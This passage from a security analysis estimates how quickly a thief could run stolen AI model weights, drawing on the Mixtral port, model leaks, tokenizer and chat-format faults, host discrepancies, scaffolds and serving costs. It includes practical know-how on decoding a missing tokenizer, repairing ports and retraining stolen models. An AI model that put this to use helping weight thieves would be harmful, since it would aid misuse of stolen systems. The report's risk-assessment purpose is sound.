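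The first version still wrote sensible text because each layer only adds the experts' output to the running total, so the model kept everything that came before.

In the change's discussion thread, *Update modeling_moe_mistral.py*, the engineer who had followed Megablocks wrote "Not sure which one is correct" and asked whether the new rule gave better results. bjoernp, who maintained the port, replied with higher scores on three benchmarks. The table shows these alongside the port's full results from DiscoResearch's *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert* and the figures Mistral published later.

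| Benchmark | Port, all eight | Port, two first | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.1 | 48.6 | Not reported |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 63.1 | 66.4 | 85.8 or 59.7 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | Not reported | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Not reported | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | Not reported | 71.7 | 70.6 |

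On WinoGrande, the improvement amounts to about 28 of the 1,267 questions in the usual set. That gain alone could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain gains on three benchmarks at once. AI News reported on the same day that developers in another chat room had also settled on picking the experts first because it gave better results.

They were right. The rule in Jiang and colleagues is to take the top two scores and then convert them into probabilities.

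Mistral's published scores would have been little help in choosing between the rules. The company's WinoGrande figure lies between the port's two results, slightly closer to the one from the wrong rule. For ARC, Jiang and colleagues give 85.8 in one table and 59.7 in another because they tested the model in two ways, and the port's score fits neither. (The other Mistral figures above come from the table with 85.8. In the other table, GSM8K is 74.4.) A 26-point difference due to the testing method would easily hide a routing error that lowered the score by three. The volunteers' comparison worked because they ran the same tests on both versions of their own port.

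### The correct version that seemed worse

One user downloaded the port on the first day and enjoyed it, but found the next day that the "spark" was gone. The model failed a riddle it had answered before, and the code it wrote was wrong and badly formatted. The user traced the difference to the updated files and went back to the old ones. The maintainer agreed that the change seemed to depart from the original implementation, even though the updated version had scored a few percent higher, and bjoernp opened a proposal on 10 December to undo it.

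On the third day the maintainer had the right rule and was preparing to replace it with the wrong one. The user had tried to keep the settings fixed, but the evidence was only a few personal questions, and a worse version of a model can do better on a few.

The proposed code had a second, much cruder fault. In the line where each expert processes its input, bjoernp had replaced the input array with the output array, which at that point contained whatever was already in the computer's memory. A model running this code would presumably produce gibberish, and anyone who tried it would notice at once. The routing error was much harder to notice because it lowered benchmark scores by only a few points, and at least one careful user preferred the result.

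bjoernp seems never to have merged the proposal, and the official code settled the question the next day. A thief would have had to settle it alone. A disciplined team would probably have trusted the benchmarks over the riddle, and it could also have measured the model's prediction error on ordinary text. But the volunteers found this error only because somebody thought of trying the other rule.

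Mixtral therefore reached first run and something close to parity within about a day, though nobody could be sure of the parity until Mistral's code came out on the fourth day. It had not reached scale. LLaMA2-Accessory's *mixtral-8x7b*, a toolkit guide, explains that the DiscoResearch port put whole experts on separate chips, whereas Mistral's version split every expert across all the chips. The toolkit supports both approaches. Splitting the experts is generally more efficient because some experts get more tokens than others, so keeping them whole gives some chips more work.

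Outsiders also had to do the work only once for the whole design. In April 2024 Mistral released a larger relative, Mixtral 8x22B, in the same way. Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, put the download at 281 gigabytes and could cite only rumours about how much text the model could take in. Yet *Mixtral 8x22b AI startup Mistral releases new open language model*, in The Decoder, reported that the model was already available to try at Together AI, a hosting company, before the official announcement. The routing code from December worked for the new model. A group that stole from one developer twice would likewise find the second port much easier, unless the developer had changed its design in between.

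### Leaks of familiar designs

NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and images, lost both its image models and much of its source code in a breach on 6 October 2022. This was close to what this report calls a whole-stack theft. The models were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and most people who downloaded them preferred to run them in a popular free program for Stable Diffusion. That program's developer added support for NovelAI's extra components within days.

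The images looked good almost immediately, but they didn't match NovelAI's. One reason was that NovelAI used the output of the second-to-last layer of the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers, while the free program used the last layer. Another reason was a small offset in how NovelAI generated random noise.

Users could find such differences because an image generator starts from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. With the same prompt, seed and settings, two correct copies should produce nearly the same picture. People settled on one picture of an anime character as a reference that anyone could check by eye. They generated it on NovelAI's paid service, then adjusted their own settings until they got the same picture. NovelAI also published a blog post on 11 October that described several of its changes, including the choice of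 layer. Without the service, most users would have had attractive pictures and no reason to suspect a problem.

LLaMA is probably the most famous leak of a language model, but it is the least informative about running a model without the developer's software. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, published the code to run it, and gave the weights to approved researchers. When the weights appeared as a torrent on 3 March, anyone with suitable chips could run them with Meta's code.

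LLaMA does show how fast one capable person can move a known design to different hardware. On 10 March, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov released the first version of llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook. Gerganov already had a library of suitable low-level operations from an earlier project on speech recognition, and Meta's code to compare with. Even so, conversions of LLaMA for other software had mistakes. Some widely used copies had the wrong numbers for the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, so the model could fail to stop when it had finished.

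miqu-1-70b needed no port at all. An anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face in late January 2024 in GGUF, so the tokenizer and settings came with the weights, and it ran in llama.cpp straight away. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on 31 January that an employee of a customer had leaked it. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2, Meta's open successor to LLaMA, which explains why existing software could run it.

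The leaked files held only compressed weights, with at most about five bits per number. Within days somebody had converted them to a standard 16-bit format so that others could fine-tune the model, although this couldn't restore the lost precision. Users also compared the model's answers with those of Mistral Medium, which the company sold as a service, and found many almost identical. That suggested the model was working properly, but the check was imperfect because an older model and its successor should differ somewhat even when both run correctly.

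### Grok-1 and the details in its code

xAI built Grok-1 with a custom training system, so the model might have been a harder case than the others if the company had released only the weights. But when it published the 314-billion-parameter model on 17 March 2024, it included a program to run it. The accompanying notes warned that the mixture-of-experts part of the program was inefficient. xAI had written it that way to avoid custom kernels and let people confirm that the model worked correctly. Outsiders thus received a slow reference version, which is very useful to anyone writing a faster one, and llama.cpp supported the model within about a week.

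The code shows what an engineer with only the weights would have had to guess. Grok-1 multiplies each token's row by about 78.38, the square root of the model's width, 6,144. An experienced engineer might well try that, since other models do the same. Grok-1 also multiplies its final scores by 0.577, or one over the square root of three, a factor with no such obvious source. Leaving it out would make the scores 1.73 times too large, which has the same effect as setting the temperature too low. The program also squeezes attention scores into the range from minus 30 to 30.

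An engineer could also have got the router wrong. Grok-1, like Mixtral, has eight experts and uses two for each token, but its code turns all eight scores into probabilities before it picks the best two, which is the rule that was wrong for Mixtral. In March 2024, an engineer working from Grok-1's weights alone would very likely have copied the routing step from Mixtral, the best-known open model with eight experts, and the experts would have contributed too much. The engineer could easily have tested for the mistake if they remembered that another rule existed.

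### How far the cases carry over to a secret theft

All of these models came with more than their weights. Even Mixtral, which came with the least of the successful cases, included its tokenizer and a list of its dimensions. Every model that outsiders ran quickly also used a published design or a close variation on one. The fast cases are therefore good evidence of how quickly outsiders can run a conventional model when they have some of its supporting files, but they don't show how long an unfamiliar operation would take. Gemma 3n is the only case here that involved one, and the attempt was one person's side project.

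The list is probably also skewed toward quick successes with popular models. People remember Mixtral because the port worked over a weekend and thousands of people wanted it. If volunteers spent a month on an obscure model's files and gave up, they had little reason to write about it.

Hundreds of people followed the Mixtral effort, but bjoernp made 15 of the 16 changes in the DiscoResearch log, building on early code by an engineer with the username dzhulgakov. LAION and HessianAI, two German research organisations, supplied the computing power. A state-backed laboratory could easily match this effort with a handful of engineers, who would work on it full time and might have written similar systems before.

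A covert team would miss the variety of public volunteers' attempts more than their labour. Volunteers wrote several separate ports of Mixtral in three days. *not much happened today* (swyx, 2023), a chat digest for 10 December, mentions another toolkit for running the model and several people already fine-tuning it. When separate groups make different guesses and publish their scores, somebody is likely to notice that one version does better. A secret project could imitate this by having two teams work independently, but it would need twice the staff. It couldn't ask strangers for help without revealing what it had. It could ask an AI model general questions, and the answers would be much more useful than those engineers could get in 2023.

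Guesses about a larger model's architecture are also harder to test. Grok-1, the largest model in the table, took up roughly 300 gigabytes. The Mixtral download would fit on a laptop's drive, and a few rented chips could run the model. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so each test needs many more chips and a program that divides the model among them. An error in that program can look just like a wrong guess about the architecture.

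The biggest difference may be what counted as success. LLaMA, Grok-1 and the first Mixtral release were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They needed no chat format, tools or scaffold, so a port that predicted the next token correctly was essentially finished. A stolen frontier model is valuable partly because it can work for hours with tools. A thief who got every layer right, as the Mixtral volunteers did by the second day, would still have to rebuild the chat format, tools and scaffold.

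## How much capability is lost when the surrounding software is wrong or missing?

Some faults in a port are obvious. *Weird result with gemma-4-E4B-i1-GGUF:Q4_K_M with llama.cpp* reports that a converted copy of Gemma 4, a family of open models that Google released in 2026, printed one unused token over and over whatever the settings. *Sharing a Swift port of Gemma 4 for mlx-swift-lm* notes that Gemma 3 code with altered settings fails as soon as it tries to load Gemma 4's weights, because the two designs differ in several places. Such an error might take an engineer days to fix, but the thief loses no capability in the end, because nobody would use the port until it was fixed.

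A silent error makes the output worse but leaves it readable. *Notes on Google Gemma 4* (Durner, 2026) gives examples of both silent and obvious errors. Some popular conversions of Gemma 4 produced garbage because they had rounded the per-layer embeddings, the small extra rows that Gemma 3n introduced, and a learned multiplier then magnified the rounding errors. Other conversions had broken or zeroed weights for images and sound. These seemed to work on text, so tests that used only written questions would have missed the problem.

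### Without the tokenizer

A thief who reproduced every layer of gpt-oss-120b exactly but lacked the tokenizer could neither write a prompt nor read the answer, which would be a series of numbers between 0 and 201,087.

The quickest fix for a missing tokenizer is to use one that the developer has already published with another model. This would have worked for gpt-oss, whose tokenizer extends the one OpenAI published for GPT-4o, mostly with markers for the chat format. The thief could check the guess by measuring the model's prediction error on ordinary text, which is around 2 with the correct tokenizer but near or above 12.2 with a wrong one, no better than random guessing.

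Developers change their tokenizers and don't publish all of them. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* notes that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a new one. A thief who stole that model before its release and had an earlier Claude's tokenizer would have had the wrong table for converting text to tokens.

Without the table that matches tokens to numbers, the thief faces something like a substitution cipher with 200,000 symbols instead of 26. Codebreakers solve such ciphers because some letters are much more common than others and tend to appear next to particular letters. The same is true of tokens, and the weights contain information about how often each number occurs and which numbers follow it. The thief would probably identify common words first, and would identify rare fragments, such as pieces of chemical names, late or never. With these gaps, the model might write decent English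 but still be bad at programming, where one wrong symbol can break the program.

Any estimate of how long this would take is a guess. A state, which has codebreakers as well as AI engineers, might need weeks. A criminal group would more likely give up or look for someone who could steal the file, which is only a few megabytes.

The right table isn't quite enough either, because the tokenizer also has rules for splitting text. If a port splits a word into two valid pieces where the original would use one, the model usually still works, so the error is silent. The developers of llama.cpp had Gemma 4's published tokenizer to copy from and still had to fix their version several times. pwilkin (2026), in *vocab*, fixed another edge case in April.

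### The chat format

A thief with a working tokenizer can give the model text to continue. To get a good assistant, the thief must also format conversations as they were formatted in training.

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without harmony, the message layout OpenAI documents for it. Every message opens with a start marker and the name of a role, such as system, developer, user or assistant. Another marker separates this header from the text, and a third closes the message. The system message gives the date, the level of reasoning effort and a list of three channels. The model reasons in the analysis channel, requests tools in the commentary channel and answers the user in the final channel. To call a tool, it puts the tool's name in the header and the details in the text, and ends with a special marker that triggers the software to run the tool. The prompt finishes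 with the opening of an assistant message, which the model completes.

Each marker is one more row of numbers in the token table. A thief with the tokenizer would see the markers' names and could guess a good deal from them, but not the finer rules, such as when to delete old reasoning from the conversation.

OpenAI's own materials were inconsistent about some of those rules. In a discussion on Hugging Face shortly after the release, users compared the template file, OpenAI's software library and its written guide. The settings file omitted the marker that ends a tool request from the list of places to stop, so the model kept writing. One user wrote that it "kind of goes off the rails". Another user, following the guide, reported that the template closed old answers with the wrong marker. An OpenAI employee replied that the guide was wrong.

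A thief might recover part of a format from the model's own output. In the same discussion, one user found it odd that the library omitted a marker before structured data, "since the model produces it". A model trained on many conversations in one layout tends to reproduce that layout, so if the port otherwise works, its output would include some examples to copy.

Long tasks can expose faults that short ones don't. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a user's post, describes an agent that worked well when a question needed a couple of tool calls. When a question needed about five or more, the agent would at some point print a raw tool request as its final answer and stop. The user had spent weeks on the problem without solving it.

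The clearest measurement of how much capability can be lost to formatting problems comes from Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test in which an engineer ran the model in the vLLM serving engine and sent it 4,000 requests. The model answered 218 of them with a valid tool call, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

The weights were the same, and the main fault was that vLLM dropped the setting that adds the opening of the assistant's message. The prompt therefore ended after the user's words, and the model continued them. vLLM also turned empty messages into lists, and the template printed the code for these lists into the prompt. Finally, vLLM discarded usable tool calls whose labels had an unexpected form. Moonshot's service avoids that problem by rewriting old labels before the model reads them, a step that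 nobody could discover from the weights.

Moonshot's staff helped diagnose the problem and changed the template. The number of valid calls then rose to 1,007, and the model called tools on nearly the same requests as it did on Moonshot's service. It also made 318 invalid calls, often to tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component named the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model can choose, but vLLM had no equivalent. The repaired results appear in Moonshot's figures for 15 November 2025, about ten weeks after the company released that version of the model.

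A similar problem affected Gemma 4 in 2026, although Google had published a template and a guide to the format. In the Swift port, a template-processing library silently corrupted the prompt, so the model loaded normally but produced incoherent text. The developer bypassed the library, built the prompt directly and matched it byte for byte with the output of a working Python version.

llama.cpp had less obvious faults. As aldehir (2026), in *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser*, explains, the program had filed the results of tools under the user's role, whereas Google's guide puts them in the model's own turn. It was also missing a stop token, so the model kept writing after it had called a tool. Google's template had a fault too. It dropped the model's reasoning between tool calls, which the guide forbids. aldehir wrote a template that keeps the reasoning, and a user who tried it reported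 "night and day results". The project adopted the repairs on 4 April, the day aldehir proposed them.

The automated post *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use* proposes the opposite change. It attributes models' repetition to a version of Google's template that keeps reasoning from earlier turns. In tests on a cut-down derivative of Gemma 4, four of 12 long tool-using runs got stuck in a loop, and none did after the reasoning was removed. Twelve runs of an altered model are weak evidence, and the proposed fix contradicts Google's guide, so most engineers would be right to ignore it. A thief would have to judge such a fix on similarly weak evidence, without a developer's guide to check it against.

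Users in aldehir's discussion also noticed that one Gemma 4 model stopped reasoning when a particular coding scaffold supplied its instructions. One user saw the same problem with the original weights, which ruled out a bad conversion, but the model reasoned normally on Google's own service. The same user found that the model skipped its reasoning with a probability above 99.99% when the prompt began with an invisible start-of-text token. Without the token, the probability was 62% for one test prompt. Adding a greeting before the instructions also restored the reasoning.

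According to a change log by danielhanchen (2026), converted copies of Gemma 4 were still receiving an official template update on 18 July, 15 weeks after aldehir's repairs.

### The same weights at different companies

Many companies run open models for paying customers. They have skilled engineers, all the published files and a financial reason to run the models correctly, so differences in how well the same model performs at each company give some idea of how much capability a competent outsider loses.

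Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each company and compares the results with Moonshot's service. It measures how many tool calls have a valid form, and also whether the model calls tools on the same requests. The second measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and $R$ is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Because sampling is random, even Moonshot's service agrees with itself only 84% of the time on this measure, and the company accepts anything above 80%. The table gives some of the November 2025 results for the September version of Kimi K2.

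| Run by | Tool calls | Valid form | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | 84% with itself |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM, after the repairs | 1,325 | 76% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Moonshot tested 14 outside deployments. Five produced only valid tool calls, and in another six, between 72% and 76% of the calls were valid. Those six probably lacked anything like the Enforcer, which Moonshot advises hosts to add. Given how few calls Nebius's copy made and its agreement of 51%, it must have missed about six in ten of the tool calls that Moonshot's made.

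Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with the K2.6 model, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores for an earlier version, K2 Thinking, to wrong sampling values. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0. But Moonshot also found widespread differences between other companies' versions and its own. It responded with a suite of six checks. One is a long mathematics test, because short tests can miss faults in how the software stores earlier text. The suite takes about 15 hours on 16 Nvidia chips.

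Hosts of gpt-oss had a similar problem in August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave each host's copy a 30-question mathematics competition 32 times. The median score was 28 correct answers at six hosts, 26 at Groq, 25 at Amazon, 24 at Microsoft's Azure and 11 at CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models.

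Azure's engineers traced their loss to an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used the medium level. They had fixed it by 15 August, ten days after the model's release. Five days later Azure and Groq had both reached 28, while Amazon was down to 24.

The differences persisted a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index in August that compares each host's copy of a model with one the firm runs itself. On a test of tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, two fifths less than the 37% scored by the firm's copy. *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists overall scores for 16 hosts as percentages of the score for the firm's copy. They range from 70% at Cloudflare and 72% at Google to 101% at Amazon, with a median of 92%.

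Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning. Under the strictest cutoffs, it got half the reference score or less on a set of very hard academic questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

Some of these losses occur because hosts limit the length of answers or compress the weights to save money, and may accept a lower score in return. A thief need not do this, but would also lack the customer complaints and developer support that help hosts find and fix problems. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared several open models across different hosts and found that the hosts were noticeably worse at serving the recent GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. Hosts fix bugs in how they serve a model over time. An unreleased model is newer than anything a host has served, and only the thief's own staff would be looking for its bugs.

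### Faults in the developer's own software

Capability can be lost even with the original software. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the service that runs its Claude models.

On 5 August, the service began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September.

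On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change after eight days.

The hardest fault to find was in the last step before sampling, where the software used an approximate method to pick out the most probable tokens quickly. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, occasionally made this method drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.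 Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and switched to an exact method.

Anthropic's regular evaluations caught none of this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give the right final answer. User complaints revealed the problem, but the mixture of symptoms made them hard to interpret.

This happened to a company with the right weights, all the software and the people who wrote it. A thief wouldn't necessarily do worse, because Anthropic was serving millions of people on three families of chips, and a thief with a few hundred users and one kind of chip would have a much simpler system. Anthropic also reports how many requests the faults affected, but not how much worse the answers were. As at Anthropic, normal benchmarks could miss a fault that a thief's users notice.

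DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published faulty code with its own model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The model uses an extra component to score earlier tokens so that it can attend only to the relevant ones. On 17 November, seven weeks after the model's release, DeepSeek (2025) acknowledged that its demonstration code handled position information wrongly in this component, which could lower the model's performance. According to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance*, engineers at Baidu found the mistake because their copy of the model did worse on long texts than DeepSeek had officially reported.

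### The scaffold

Outsiders can measure how much the scaffold matters by holding the model fixed and changing only the program around it.

Epoch AI compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs real faults in Python projects and tests check the result. Switching scaffolds changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives a range of about 55% to 72% across three scaffolds. Prompt wording mattered much less on simple questions. When Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on a science test, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions.

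A developer's scaffold can also outdo a good independent one. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) compared Epoch's results with OpenAI's. GPT-5.1 solved 68% of the problems with Epoch's scaffold, while OpenAI had reported 76.3%. The gap amounts to about 40 of the 484 problems used in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of it may come from settings other than the scaffold.

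An eight-point difference in the success rate per task matters more on long projects. Suppose a project consists of ten such tasks, all of which must succeed, and that the outcomes are independent. A model with a success rate of 76.3% would finish the project 6.7% of the time, and one with 68% would finish it 2.1% of the time. Real agents can notice a failure and try again, which narrows the difference, but a poor scaffold can make failures harder to notice.

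How the scaffold connects to the model can matter even more than the tools. According to Epoch, the developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer service with tools, through the company's own interface than through the standard one that most hosts offer.

Good general scaffolds are free, so a thief doesn't have to build one from scratch. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports testing every model with Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Scaffold code has also leaked before. Epoch found that scaffolds make the biggest difference to weaker models, so a stolen frontier model might lose less capability than Kimi K2 Thinking did.

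However, these results come from models whose developers expected outsiders to use them with many different scaffolds. An unreleased model might have been trained to use only its developer's private tools. For example, if it had learned to hand work to a hundred copies of itself through a particular program, a command line would be a poor substitute. Nobody has published a measurement of how much capability would be lost in such a case.

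Further training could recover much of the lost capability. Because the thief has the weights, they could train the model to use new tools and a new chat format. This would take a tiny fraction of the original training cost, because the model can already plan a task and check its work and mainly has to learn different names and layouts. Training would also adapt the weights to small errors in the port, such as a slightly wrong constant, without anyone having to find them.

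The thief can train the stolen model to use a new scaffold only once their software runs the model fairly accurately, and this requires training software as well. The thief also needs examples to train on. If weaker models write them, the stolen model may learn to imitate weaker work. Automatically checked tasks, such as programs with tests, avoid this because the model learns from its own successes. A state-backed laboratory that already trains its own agents would have thousands of such tasks and could probably, within weeks, recover most of the capability lost with the original scaffold. A criminal group would more likely accept the loss.

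### A weak model or a faulty port?

Nearly every repair described above began with someone comparing the model's results to a known reference. vLLM's engineer knew that Kimi K2 should make about 1,286 valid tool calls. Baidu's engineers could check against DeepSeek's report, and Gemma 4's users could check against Google's service. Epoch says that evaluators who use other companies' hosts have to experiment until they reproduce known scores.

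Artificial Analysis builds its own reference copies but still relies on settings recommended by the developer and the serving engine, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, these settings include a tokenizer mode and two model-specific programs that read the output. For Meta's Muse Spark Open, the firm also had to install a fix for the program that reads tool calls.

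A thief with an unreleased model has no recommended settings or reference scores. If the model solves 68% of a benchmark on the thief's software, that might be its true score, or it might be capable of 76% with software that ran it correctly. Moonshot worries that even users of open models, who can compare their results with Moonshot's own service, can't distinguish "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations".

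The score of the developer's latest public model is a rough minimum for an unreleased successor. If the stolen model scores lower, something is almost certainly wrong. If it scores higher, the thief still has to change one part of the port at a time and see whether the score improves, as the Mixtral volunteers did when a published score would have misled them.

Chance limits how small a fault this method can find. If two versions of a port each attempt $n$ problems and solve a share of about $p$, the typical random difference between their scores is

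$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two versions of a model each solve about 70% of 484 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.9 percentage points. A fault that lowered the score by eight points would stand out, but a two-point fault would not. Five two-point faults could therefore lower a port's score by ten points without any one of them being noticed. Reducing the standard error to one point would require each version to attempt about 4,200 problems, which takes a lot of computing on long agentic tasks. Scoring both versions on the same problems helps somewhat, because differences in problem difficulty then cancel out.

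Tests on plain text take fewer resources and are much more sensitive, since each page provides hundreds of predictions to score. They can reveal mistakes in the layers, but they are of little use for checking the chat format or the tools.

A team that doesn't know how well the model originally performed might stop work on a port that has lost a tenth of its ability, or spend a month looking for a fault in a model that was never any better. Documents stolen along with the weights could resolve the uncertainty if they included the developer's own test results.

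### When a worse copy is good enough

A thief can gain from a port that performs worse than the original. The first test is whether it beats the best model the thief could already use, and the thief can run that test without reference outputs by giving both models the same work.

In some fields, a stolen model could lose much of its capability and still easily outperform models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, counts an attempt as a pass if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passes 1.2% of the time and Kimi K3 never does. If a faulty port of Sonnet 5.5 lost half its passes, it would still pass more than four times as often as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The loss could be larger than half, though, because the standard is so strict that a few extra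 slips per attempt could turn most passes into failures.

In other fields, the lead over open models is small enough for a modest fault to erase it. In November 2026, one set of ratings from Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.2 at 1753 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1746, a difference well within the margin of error. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model in that comparison, on its general index. If a thief lost a tenth of such a model's ability while porting it, they would have done better to download the open one. An unreleased model should be further ahead because it is newer, but how far ahead will depend on the model.

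How much a worse port matters also depends on whether the thief can check the results. Suppose a task has an automatic test, and the original model succeeds in 10% of attempts while the port succeeds in 5%. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the thief needs 29 independent attempts with the original and 59 with the port, so the worse port only doubles the computing bill. A laboratory that wanted advice on which experiment to run next would have no automatic test, and extra attempts would produce more suggestions without showing which one to trust.

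## What do hardware and large-scale serving add to the difficulty?

Everything a thief does with a port takes computing power, including extra attempts. How much work the thief gets out of a stolen model depends on how many chips they have and how efficiently their software uses them.

### Room for the weights and the context

A port normally keeps the weights in the fast memory attached to its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. One trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte, which requires at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes each. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, which would leave 536 gigabytes for everything else.

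Most of that space goes to stored context. For each token, every attention layer calculates a key, which later tokens use to judge whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Calculating these again for every new token would be very slow, so the serving engine stores them. The memory they take is

$$M = 2\,L\,h\,d\,b\,n\,u$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of heads that have their own keys and values, $d$ the length of each key or value, $b$ the bytes per number, $n$ the tokens in the context and $u$ the number of requests in progress. The 2 is there because the engine stores both keys and values.

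Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and eight such heads, with 128 numbers in each key and value. At two bytes per number, the keys and values take 516 kilobytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 66 gigabytes, and the eight-chip server's spare memory would hold eight such contexts.

DeepSeek-V3 stores one short compressed list per layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. This takes 70 kilobytes per token, so the same server would have room for 59 contexts. The saving depends on the code. A port could expand the lists into full keys and values for all 128 heads before storing them, and its answers would be just as good, but by the formula above it would need 4 megabytes per token and the server would have room for only one context.

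Someone who wants only one answer at a time can use much cheaper hardware. Zhao and colleagues mention an open program, KTransformers, that runs the whole of DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so most of the experts can stay in cheap ordinary memory. A criminal group could afford such a server, or could rent an eight-chip server for about $11,500 a month at $2 per chip per hour.

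### Why a simple port is expensive to run

To produce a token, the chips must read from memory all the weights that the token uses. If 100 requests are in progress, the chips can read a weight once and apply it to all 100 in little more time, which is called batching. A port that handles one request at a time leaves the chips' arithmetic circuits idle for most of each step while they wait for weights.

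DeepSeek's *Day 6* describes the company's own serving system and gives figures for 24 hours in February 2025. Each server of eight Nvidia H800 chips produced about 14,800 tokens per second, while each user received 20 to 22, so a server must have been generating about 700 answers at once. DeepSeek estimated that the whole service cost $87,072 that day, assuming $2 per chip per hour. That comes to $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the prompts.

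If a simple port on one of those servers wrote one answer at a time, at 100 tokens per second, its output would cost $44 per million tokens, about 85 times as much. That is almost nine times the upper limit of RAND's estimate for running stolen weights, which is half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million.

Batching works less well for a mixture of experts unless the batch is very large. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, different requests use different experts, so a larger batch also means more weights to read. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, or one in 32. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently, a batch of $n$ tokens would use this share of the experts:

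$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{32}\right)^n$$

In a mixture-of-experts model where one token uses 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 tokens uses 64%. The batch therefore requires reading 20 times as many expert weights from memory as a single token, which saves little over processing the 32 tokens separately. A batch of 100 tokens uses 96% of the experts. Beyond that size, extra requests add almost no reading, so the cost per token falls quickly. A thief with a few dozen users would never reach batches that large.

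DeepSeek also spreads the experts across many chips. When the model is generating text, one copy occupies 144 chips, each holding two of the selectable experts per layer, plus one that every token uses. This leaves more memory on each chip for stored context, which allows larger batches. But the chips have to send every token to its experts and back in each layer. DeepSeek splits the batch in two so that the chips can compute one half while sending the other. It also keeps extra copies of the busiest experts, because one overloaded chip delays all the others.

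Separate groups of servers process the prompts and generate the answers. A model can process all of a prompt's tokens together, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, but it generates only one token per request at a time and spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. If the same chips did both jobs, every long new prompt would interrupt the answers already in progress. DeepSeek's totals for the day imply that on average about 95 servers were processing prompts and 131 were generating answers.

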